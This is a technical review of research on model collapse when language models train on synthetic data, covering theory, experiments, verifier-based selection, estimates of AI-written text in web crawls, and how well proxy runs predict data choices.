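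Some of the loss comes from finite samples. Suppose a generator learns how often each bird species appears in a corpus of a million sentences. A species that appears on average once in a million sentences has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the corpus, in which case the generator will never produce it. The next model trains on a million of the generator's sentences, so a species that survived the first step can still drop out at the second, and a lost species cannot return. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this resampling continues long enough, only one species is left, and that each species' chance of being the one left equals its original frequency.

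Complete collapse of this kind is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the number of generations before a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred once can vanish in the first generation, while one that occurred 10,000 times should last for thousands of generations.

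The way developers generate text can speed up the loss of rare content, because common methods reduce or remove it even when the generator has learned it. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, but developers often favour the likely ones. *Top-p sampling* at 0.9 chooses only among the most likely tokens that together account for about 90 per cent of the probability. Lowering the *temperature* makes unlikely tokens less likely without excluding them. At a temperature of 0.9, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 2,150 times less likely. *Beam search* compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable.

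### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then gave this model each 64-token passage of the training set and had it write the next 64 tokens by beam search. These outputs formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

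Later models trained on none of the original text ended up 20 to 28 perplexity points worse than the first model, a large loss, though they still did far better than before fine-tuning. When a random 10 per cent of the original text stayed in the training data at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

Most of the later models' text was more predictable than before, but they also made new errors, writing passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

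This experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but the conditions were severe. Beam search is an extreme way of favouring likely text, and in the main test each generation completely replaced the one before.

### A floor where the generator's knowledge ends

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) derives how losing rare cases changes a scaling law. It uses the heavy-tailed model described earlier, in which each pattern has one correct answer, pattern frequency falls with rank k as k^−a, and a student trained on T human samples has an error proportional to T^(−(a−1)/a).

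Now suppose that the generator's output stops at rank k. The student can never learn the patterns beyond that rank, and their combined frequency is proportional to k^−(a−1). Leaving aside constants, the error on human data is

error ≈ T^−(a−1)/a + k^−(a−1)

The second term is a floor because it doesn't contain T. If a = 1.5 and the generator produces only the 10,000 most common patterns, the floor is 10,000^(−0.5), or 0.01. The ordinary term is T^(−1/3), which falls to 0.01 at a million samples.

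| Training samples | Error with human data | Error with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The curves are close at small sizes, so a developer who tested only up to 100,000 samples might conclude that synthetic data is nearly as good as human data. In general, the two terms become equal at about k^a samples, after which more synthetic data hardly helps.

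A generator that samples from its full distribution still has a cut-off, because its training data was finite. If it was trained on T₀ human samples, it learns the patterns down to a rank of about T₀^(1/a), which is again 10,000 for a million samples and a = 1.5. Substituting this rank into the formula gives a floor of T₀^(−(a−1)/a), which is the generator's own error. In this theory, a student can therefore approach its generator but not surpass it.

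Lowering the temperature has a different effect, since it makes rare patterns rarer without removing them. The frequencies then fall as k^−a′, with a′ = a divided by the temperature, and the data exponent drops from (a−1)/a to (a−1)/a′. With a = 1.5 and a temperature of 0.9, it drops from 0.33 to 0.30. The improvement slows, but no floor appears. (*A Tale of Tails* states the condition as a′ being smaller than a, but by its own formula the slowdown requires a larger a′.)

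### Losses over several generations

If each generation trains on T₀ samples from the last, Dohmatob and colleagues estimate that every generation adds another copy of the floor. After n generations, the error is

error ≈ T^−(a−1)/a + n·T₀^−(a−1)/a

In the example, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.06 after five generations of a million samples each. A million samples of fifth-generation text would then give the same error as only about 4,600 human samples.

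This probably overstates the damage from sampling alone. If the time to forget a word is proportional to its count, as Suresh and colleagues found, then after n generations a model should have lost the words that occurred fewer than about n times. That is similar to shrinking the original corpus by a factor of n. Five generations would then raise the floor from 0.01 to about 0.017 instead of 0.05. The linear formula adds a full loss for every generation, even though the first generation has already removed many of the patterns most at risk.

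Decoding settings can do more damage than finite sampling. In simulations of artificial token sequences by Dohmatob and colleagues, finite samples alone caused only mild collapse over the generations, but top-p sampling at 0.9 or a temperature of 0.9 made it much worse.

### Mixing in human data

Later researchers proposed keeping some of the human data as a simple remedy, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes. In the heavy-tailed model, any fixed share of human data eventually restores progress. If the share is π, the error stays near the floor until the mixture contains about k^a/π samples. It then falls as

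error ≈ (πT)^−(a−1)/a

With 2 per cent human data, the plateau in the example lasts until about 50 million samples, when the mixture contains a million human samples. From then on, the error is the same as if the model had trained on the human samples alone. The plateau therefore ends only if human data keeps growing with the mixture.

Synthetic data can still help when human data is scarce. In the example, a developer with 10,000 human samples would have an error of 0.046, and adding 10 million samples from the generator would cut it to about 0.015. This works because the generator learned from far more human data than the developer has.

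A developer could also buy only the missing rare cases. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this removes the floor if the new data starts where the generator's coverage ends. They call it worthless to buy only rarer data, but this is too strong. If the generator's coverage ends at rank 10,000 and the purchased data starts at rank 20,000, the patterns in between stay unlearned. The floor then keeps the same order of magnitude in the mathematical sense, because it shrinks only by a constant factor, but it falls to 29 per cent of its original height.

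The recovery depends on each pattern having a single correct answer. In ordinary language a sentence can continue in many ways, and a generator that leaves out unusual continuations gives wrong probabilities for the rest. A model trained on the mixture learns probabilities between the human and synthetic ones. Dohmatob and colleagues note that their recovery theorem cannot hold exactly in this case, because the mixture's difference from human text always leaves some error.

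### Tests on arithmetic and Llama 2

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the predicted floor on small transformers that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. These models learn the answers in groups, starting with the easiest. If they have not yet learned the correct divisor, they give the largest one they have learned that divides both numbers. For example, a model working in base 10 answers 10 for 210 and 140, although the correct answer is 70.

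The generators trained on about 300 million correct examples. New models then trained on either the generators' answers or correct answers. The table shows how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 each model learned.

| Number base | Generator | Synthetic, 60 million examples | Correct, 60 million | Synthetic, 1 billion | Correct, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
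| 420 | 38 | 38 | 34 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

Models trained on synthetic answers at first learned at least as fast as those trained on correct answers, perhaps because the generator had replaced the hard cases with simpler ones. In every base, they then stopped improving exactly at the generator's level, while the models trained on correct answers kept learning. An early comparison can be misleading because it misses this clear floor.

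Dohmatob and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of real and synthetic data, ten in each of three bases, and counted how many learned a divisor that the generator had not learned. With 9 per cent synthetic answers, 25 of the 30 models succeeded. With 50 per cent, 17 did, usually after a longer delay, and with 73 per cent, none did. The researchers suggest that these last runs stopped too early, at about 3 billion examples. A simpler explanation is that 73 per cent of the examples of a hard case had the same wrong answer, which would remain the best single guess however long training continued.

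The language-model test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. A fine-tuned model generated the last 32 tokens of each passage from the first 96, with top-p and temperature both at 0.9. The next model was trained on these endings and tested on human-written ones. More first-generation text still lowered the loss, but by less than human text did, and second-generation text was much less useful. Replacing a random 2 per cent of the generated data with human text at each generation greatly reduced the damage.

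These results broadly agree with the theory but provide little evidence about pretraining. Every generation started again from the original Llama 2, which had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, and the human openings kept the generator on topic. The main experiment also combined finite samples, top-p sampling and a low temperature, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### When errors build up in regression

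The heavy-tailed model treats the generator's missing knowledge as the problem. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, study wrong answers instead. They use linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by weighting d inputs and adding them up. A generator estimates the weights from T₀ noisy examples and uses them to label examples for the next generator. After n generations, a final student trains on T examples. Its average squared error, compared with the true rule, is approximately

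error = σ²d/(T − d) + nσ₀²d/(T₀ − d)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the student's labels and σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the labels used by the generators. The student can average out the noise in its own labels, so the first term vanishes as T grows. It cannot average out the generator's errors, because, as in back-translation, they are the same in every example.

One of the paper's simulations used 300 inputs, generators trained on 600 examples, and variances of 0.01 and 0.04. With these values, the floor is 0.04 after one generation and 0.20 after five. After one generation, increasing the student's examples from 1,000 to a million lowers the first term from 0.0043 to almost nothing, but lowers the total only from 0.044 to 0.040.

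Here the damage grows in proportion to the number of generations, because each generator adds independent errors of the same average size. If the mth generation instead trains on m times as much data as the first, the total error grows only as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, reaching about 5 times the first generation's error after 100 generations. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that, for regression and for fitting bell curves, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use.

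Synthetic labels can also lower the exponent when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, with variances that follow a power law. In one of the paper's examples, with noise-free final labels, the error on clean data falls as T^−1.5. If noisy generators supply the labels and their own training sets grow in step with T, the best achievable error falls only as T^−0.6. Each tenfold increase in data removes 75 per cent of the error instead of 97 per cent. The amount of regularisation also has to change, because the setting that works best on clean data can make the error rise as the amount of synthetic data grows.

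The formulas matched simulations, and models trained on handwritten digits showed similar patterns. Neither test involved a language model.

### How a small synthetic share can halt progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, extend the regression analysis to mixtures. A share p of the T training examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule, whose predictions differ from the true ones by an average squared amount of c². When T is much larger than d, the student's error is

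error ≈ σ²d/T + p²c²

With plenty of data, the student learns a blend of the two rules, weighted by their shares of the examples. If 10 per cent of the examples follow a rule that is off by c, the blend is off by a tenth of c, and the squared error is a hundredth of c². More data only makes the student learn the blend more precisely.

For example, take 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and a c² of 0.1, which the paper treats as high-quality synthetic data.

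| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples at which the ordinary error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00001 | 10 million |
| 10% | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 4,000 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A small share of synthetic data can halt progress because it adds a fixed error, which eventually exceeds the ordinary error as that falls towards zero. According to the paper's abstract, even 1 per cent synthetic data can cause collapse. In this example, however, that share matters only after 100,000 examples per parameter, and the resulting error is tiny. The paper uses "collapse" to mean that improvement stops, not that the model produces nonsense, as it did in the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues.

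Adding synthetic examples reduces error only when the dataset is small. When 10 per cent of the examples are synthetic, the mixture gives a lower error than its human part alone up to about 11,000 examples, but at a million examples its error is ten times higher. Dohmatob and colleagues also show that giving synthetic examples less weight does not avoid the problem, since the best weight shrinks towards zero as the data grows. In their simulations, repeatedly retraining the generator on a mixture with human data restored the original exponent, but the results were still worse than training on the human data alone.

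They then tested two-layer networks on handwritten digits, where errors levelled off as the synthetic share rose, as the theory predicts. For language, they trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on short children's stories. One model wrote new stories from the original prompts, sampling from its full distribution, and later models trained on mixtures of the original and new stories. Even moderate synthetic shares slowed the fall in loss. The researchers expected a plateau or a very low exponent with more data, but the runs did not reach either. The stories treated as real also came from a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment compared a strong generator's output with a weaker one's.

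In the theory, poor synthetic data can harm larger models more, although it may harm very large ones less. When GPT-2 models of three sizes were trained only on synthetic stories, the larger models did better than the smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion. By then the models had probably trained on each story several times, so ordinary overfitting may explain much of the reversal.

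### What the floors assume

These floors appear only if the generator's error stays fixed while the student's data grows. In the regression analysis, c² is roughly proportional to 1/T₀, so a generator trained on more human data makes smaller errors. If its training set grows in step with the student's, both terms in the formula for mixtures shrink at the same rate. Synthetic data then raises the coefficient but doesn't create a floor. The OPT, Llama 2 and GPT-2 experiments did not test this, because the original human corpus (or, for GPT-2, the original stories) stayed the same size.

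The regression model also cannot distinguish synthetic examples from real ones, whereas a language model often can. An ideal language model that has perfectly learned a mixture of half human and half synthetic documents gives each human document at least half the probability that a perfect model of human text would give it. Its extra loss is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per document, which is about 0.0014 nats per token in a 500-token document. The first few sentences usually show whether a document is human or synthetic, and the model can predict the rest accordingly. Real models have limited size and data, so they will do worse, but the p²c² formula is a poor guide to how large a floor to expect in language modelling.

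The analyses also measure error on the original distribution, and the language-model experiments likewise tested on held-out text from the original corpus. This is the right test for a model that should predict human text in all its variety, but, as with filtered corpora, it also penalises a model for no longer predicting unwanted text. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the real one, so even carefully edited human text could cause collapse under that definition. A developer who wants correct answers more than faithful imitation may prefer training data that differs from the original distribution.

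The main results assume that the developer trains on everything the generator produces. The language-model experiments came close to this, since the only filter in the GPT-2 study removed stories with obvious defects such as unwanted symbols. Developers can instead check synthetic answers and reject the wrong ones, so that the student trains on fewer errors than the generator makes.

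## When synthetic data does not cause collapse

Researchers who disagree about model collapse often mean different things by it. In the standard regression analysis, error grows without limit if each generation of synthetic data replaces the data before it. If developers keep the old data and add the new, the error stays bounded, although it may stop falling. Checking synthetic data can improve a model as well as prevent harm, because the check adds information that the generator lacks. About a quarter of web pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited, but it is unclear whether training on newer crawls produces worse models.

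### Eight definitions of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never stated which one they were using. Three definitions require test error on real data to rise over successive generations, whether by any amount, catastrophically, or without bound. A fourth is a change in the scaling law. The other four describe the model's output: its variety shrinks towards nothing, distinct kinds of example vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things the original data would never contain.

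Two teams can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a generator of face photographs, adding its output to the original photographs each time. A standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

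Unbounded error and the loss of rare cases can occur together without one causing the other. Shumailov and colleagues proved that error grows without bound when each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one. The curve also narrows over time, so rare values disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows without bound because the centre of the curve drifts. After t generations of n samples each, the expected squared drift is t/n times the original variance, while the narrowing adds only a limited amount to the error.

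Rare cases can also disappear with almost no effect on average error. If a model loses facts that make up 0.1 per cent of test tokens, and its loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. The floors that Dohmatob and colleagues derived are a separate case, because a model at such a floor has stopped improving but isn't getting worse.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

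In the main language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Developers normally keep their old data, and model-written text builds up on the web alongside human text, so they can train on both.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement and accumulation in the same kind of linear regression as before, with d weights and label noise of variance σ². The first model trains on T human examples. In each later generation, the latest model labels another T examples, with new noise. Under accumulation, the next model trains on all the examples collected so far.

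By generation n, the newest examples make up 1/n of the data. They agree with the previous model except for their noise, so the new model differs from the previous one by only 1/n of the error that the noise in one batch would cause on its own. Squaring this gives 1/n², and the total error is

error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the new examples replace the old ones, the sum becomes n, which gives the steady growth described earlier. Using ever larger synthetic sets only slows that growth.

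The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The last column assumes that T is much larger than d.

| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate | Same amount of human data as accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.64 | 0 |

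### A bounded error can still be a plateau

After 100 generations of accumulation, the last model has 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is 63 per cent higher. The same amount of human data would have reduced the error by 99 per cent. A developer could get about the same error as the last model by training on 61 per cent of the original human examples. Training on all the original examples and no synthetic data would therefore have been better in this setting.

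This agrees with *Strong Model Collapse*, where the error has a floor of p²c² for a synthetic share p and a generator with a squared error of c². As synthetic data accumulates, p approaches 1 and the floor rises toward c² but cannot exceed it, so the error is bounded there too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model trained this way has avoided collapse because its error doesn't keep rising, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed because its error doesn't keep falling.

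If new human data keeps arriving, synthetic data doesn't create an error floor, because each generator has learned from more human data than the last. Suppose a share h of every new batch is human and the latest model labels the rest. The human examples in the nth batch then reduce the model's existing error by a fraction of about h/n. Over many generations, the squared error falls roughly as 1/n if h is above one half. If h is below one half, the synthetic data lowers the exponent, and the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2h). With 10 per cent human data, each tenfold increase in data removes 37 per cent of the squared error, compared with 90 per cent for human data alone.

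Even so, training on the human examples alone would eventually give a lower error, because the generator's labels contain no information about the true rule that the student could not learn from those examples. A real language model may still gain from such data, as it does from rewrites, but that gain is not possible in regression.

Developers also rarely train on all the data that has accumulated. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments by Kazdan and colleagues (2024) in which each model trained on a sample of the human and synthetic data accumulated so far. The test loss appeared to level off, but nobody had proved that it must. Some proofs for full accumulation also assume that the amount of new synthetic data does not grow too quickly.

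### Tests on language models and images

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They trained a small model on the stories, used it to generate a new collection of the same size, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the process. Each new collection either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table shows the loss, in nats per token, for the first and fourth models.

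| Model and original data | First model | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Same, with stories written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Same as first row, with one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| One fifth of the stories, three epochs | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

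Accumulation lowered the loss in every case, while replacement always raised it, especially at the low temperature. With replacement, the loss in the first two rows had reached 2.91 and 9.85 by the tenth generation. Making each replacement set as large as the accumulated data limited the fourth model's loss in the first row to 2.18, still well above the original.

Repeating the original stories worked better than adding synthetic ones. In the runs that used one fifth of the original stories, the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first and reached a loss of 2.28. Three epochs on the same original stories took less training and gave 1.99. A single pass through the full collection gave 1.82, so the improvement from accumulation doesn't show that the synthetic stories were as useful as new ones. The comparison is also weak evidence about human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4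 wrote TinyStories.

Results for other kinds of data were mixed. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate the shapes of drug molecules, accumulation kept the test loss roughly constant. For models that generated pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't prevent it. The faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but they seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. Keeping the original data therefore doesn't guarantee that rare features survive in a model's output.

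Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after weighing published results by how closely each study resembles real pretraining. They expect that error won't rise catastrophically or without bound, that models will lose some rare cases, and that scaling laws may change in ways not yet measured. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, and which assumptions count as realistic is partly a matter of judgement. But the experiments support distinguishing runaway error, which developers can readily avoid, from the loss of rare cases, which may be harder to prevent.

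### Selection as a source of information

In the cases so far, each new model trains on the previous model's outputs without filtering. Selecting which outputs to keep can add information if the selection is made by something outside the generator. Each yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit, but a generator can produce millions of answers to judge, so those bits can add up.

A model might find a valid proof of a theorem only once in 1,000 attempts. A proof checker, which tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, can reject the other 999. A student model trained on the remaining proof learns from a correct argument that the generator would rarely have produced. Tests can filter generated code in a similar way, though a wrong program can pass if the tests are incomplete. People also filter synthetic text when they publish only the outputs they like, but they may choose for style instead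 of accuracy.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how many good answers such selection could recover. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true values.

The model's ordinary answer was correct 20.2 per cent of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was correct 60.4 per cent of the time, but the candidate with the highest probability was correct only 19.2 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities failed to pick out many of the correct answers it produced, so an external check could improve the selection considerably.

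### How accurate the verifier must be

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues analysed a task with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic examples. Suppose that a share p of the generator's labels are wrong, and that the verifier accepts a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. They proved that a student trained on the accepted examples learns the best possible classifier if

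p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Rearranging gives (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. If most of the kept labels are wrong, the student learns to give the opposite of every correct label.

Without a verifier, the student can learn from the generator's labels only if fewer than half of them are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of the correct labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones raises this limit to 75 per cent. If 60 per cent of the labels are wrong, this verifier keeps 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so most of the remaining labels are correct and the student can still learn.

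The condition is this lenient because errors average out in the theorem's setting. In practice, a generator and verifier may share a misunderstanding about one type of question. Most of the kept answers could then be correct even though most answers to that type of question were wrong, and more data would only reinforce the mistake.

An imperfect verifier can limit progress. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, when the verifier's decision boundary was 15 degrees away from the correct one, students did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more, probably because larger datasets taught them the verifier's errors more precisely. Even if selection removes one plateau, performance can therefore level off again at a point set by the verifier.

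On the eigenvalue task, a student transformer trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than its generator, despite having 50 times as many training examples. Training only on the correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. When Feng and colleagues let through a growing share of wrong answers, the student still beat the generator until the limit in the formula fell to about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting all of the correct answers and 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

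They consider 0.65 close to the generator's error rate and therefore consistent with the theory. But the generator's accuracy was 20.2 per cent, so its error rate was about 80 per cent. By that figure, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct when the student matched its generator. Perhaps many of the wrong answers were near misses whose errors partly cancelled out. In any case, the theorem's threshold is for two labels and doesn't apply directly to numerical answers.

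### When a stronger model judges the data

Many tasks have no exact check, so a developer may want a stronger model to judge the data. Feng and colleagues tried this with news summaries. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries. They then used the model to summarise every article in the collection and trained new models on a selection of its summaries.

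The best method kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Even when it kept only one eighth of the synthetic summaries, the resulting model did better than one trained on all the human summaries. However, this method needs a human summary of every article, so it shows what selection could achieve but doesn't remove the need for human data.

Selecting the summaries to which a fine-tuned Llama 3 gave the highest probability worked about as well as random choice, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better and produced a model that beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method selected examples that were easy to learn from, and that the additional articles supplied new information. The test doesn't rule out stronger models as judges, because a high probability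 mainly shows that a summary resembles what Llama 3 would have written, and the researchers never used Llama 3 to assess accuracy or completeness.

Even a perfect verifier can make training data less varied, because filtering out wrong answers doesn't ensure that rare cases are kept. Suppose a generator solves 90 per cent of easy problems and 5 per cent of hard ones. If it attempts equal numbers of each and the verifier keeps every correct solution, about 95 per cent of the kept solutions are to easy problems. To prevent this, a developer would have to generate many more attempts at hard problems or limit the number of easy ones.

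### Model-written text in web crawls

Synthetic text is accumulating quickly on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24 per cent of the pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited (95 per cent interval: 22.9 to 24.4 per cent). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has since risen by 8.1 points a year.

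AI detectors make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for them. They used texts of known origin to estimate how often the detectors missed model-written text, and pages from before 2022 to estimate how often they wrongly flagged human writing. The narrow interval depends on these corrections also working for newer models and for the varied text on the web.

The share varies widely between parts of the web.

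| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central in the web's link network | 11.6% |
| Sites least central in the network | 27.5% |

Other measurements differ in what they count. A draft of Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* estimates that about 1 in 10 .com pages show signs of AI authorship. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pew covered only English pages and didn't correct for detector errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated text became substantially more common on newly archived English pages from 2022 to mid-2025. Graphite found that the AI-written share of newly published English articles had been roughly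 stable since early 2025. The AI-written share of all pages can still rise, because the new articles join older pages that people wrote.

The web pages that chatbots retrieve may contain more synthetic text than the web as a whole. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran a classifier on pages that ChatGPT had cited in answers to a set of questions. The classifier labelled 38.9 per cent of the pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent of a new set of pages in June. These figures depend on the questions and on the classifier's accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the Common Crawl estimates.

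These percentages don't measure the synthetic share of a training corpus. Visokay and colleagues count pages, not tokens, and include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Such pages may contain new facts, as a model's rewrite of human text can. Developers also filter their crawls. A filter that favours well-known sites would remove much of the synthetic text, but one that favours polished explanations might keep more of it.

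The surveys also don't show whether newer crawls train worse models. Testing this would require training identical models on equal amounts of text from, for example, 2021 and 2026, with the same filters, and comparing them on human-written text. It would also require separating the effect of synthetic text from that of other changes in the web. For example, a model trained on the 2021 crawl would do badly on questions about later events.

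Common Crawl still provides its older crawls, including those in DCLM-Pool. If newer pages turn out to be poor training data, developers can limit the harm by using the older crawls to teach general language skills. They have less choice for recent events and discoveries, which older pages don't cover.

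## How well small runs predict the effect of a data choice

Developers usually choose training data using *proxy runs*, small training runs that stand in for a large one. If the data recipe stays the same, proxy runs can predict the loss of a run with a hundred times the compute to within about 1 per cent. They correctly predict which of two corpora will produce the better large model about four times out of five, and they predict task scores less accurately than loss. Their predictions are worst when the large run has to repeat text that the proxy run used only once or twice.

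### The loss of a larger run on the same data

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that a scaling-law forecast typically requires models that share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in size and amount of training. Under these conditions, forecasts can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to particle-physics models that took at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs each, then predicts the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 per cent and the largest was 0.66 per cent. All the models trained on the same collection of a billion jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce.

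Results are similar for language models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas to 221 runs from the Chinchilla experiments, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and uses them to predict the results of 24 runs with larger models. The average error was 1.34 per cent for a power law and 0.79 per cent for a formula that lets the slope change. The 1.1 per cent error that Roberts and colleagues reported for their 22-billion-parameter run falls between the two.

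*Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026), by Will Held and the Marin Community, an open project that trains language models, describes a longer extrapolation. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the models share a recipe for compute-optimal training and learned from an English-heavy mixture of web text. Held treats departures from the compute-optimal balance separately, as a penalty to measure. The extrapolation therefore follows one recipe to larger scales and doesn't test whether small runs can be used to choose between recipes.

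An error of 1 per cent in the predicted loss can still matter when choosing between two corpora. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.37 nats. One per cent of that is 0.024 nats, which is how much the loss would fall if the model trained on about 40 per cent more text. If each token of one corpus were as useful as 1.4 tokens of another, separate forecasts with errors of this size could rank the corpora in the wrong order. The errors may partly cancel, as they did when Roberts and colleagues compared rewrite fractions, but a developer can't assume they will.

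The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the formula, and perhaps on the corpus. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* uses five small models to predict how three models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters would do on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Without a floor in the formula, the predictions were off by about 22 per cent. Adding a floor reduced the prediction error to 5.9 per cent for models trained on the standard corpus, but only to 10.2 per cent for models trained on a deduplicated version. There were only three models to predict for each corpus, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

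A fitted law can predict losses fairly well even when its exponent is uncertain. Qin and colleagues fitted their law for fresh and repeated text to small models and used it to predict the losses of larger ones. The typical error was between 5 and 8 per cent, however many sizes they included in the fit. The data exponent was 0.35 when the largest fitted model had 60 or 100 million parameters and 0.49 when it had 190 million, although they report that it was stable once the fit included models of up to 60 million. Those two exponents imply very different losses at a thousand times the data.

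*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if the tuning is rigorous, but advises care in extrapolating these laws.

### Picking the better of two corpora

A developer choosing a corpus only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so they might skip the scaling law, train one small model on each corpus and pick the one that scores best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) tested how often this works. It used 25 corpora from well-known collections, including C4, DCLM-Baseline and several filtered or mixed versions. It trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size and about 100 training tokens per parameter. It then compared the corpora in pairs, and counted a corpus as better if its billion-parameter models scored higher, on average, on ten multiple-choice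 tests.

Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each of these models used about a fiftieth of the compute of a billion-parameter model. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. It is unclear how much these errors matter, because the measure counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal corpora the same as one between a good corpus and a bad one.

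Reliability varied greatly between tests. Small models could rank corpora for ARC-Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model did much better than guessing until the billion-parameter runs were under way. A test works well for ranking corpora when scores differ widely between corpora but little between repeated runs on the same corpus. Even at one billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between runs that differed only in their random seed reached 2 percentage points for some corpora.

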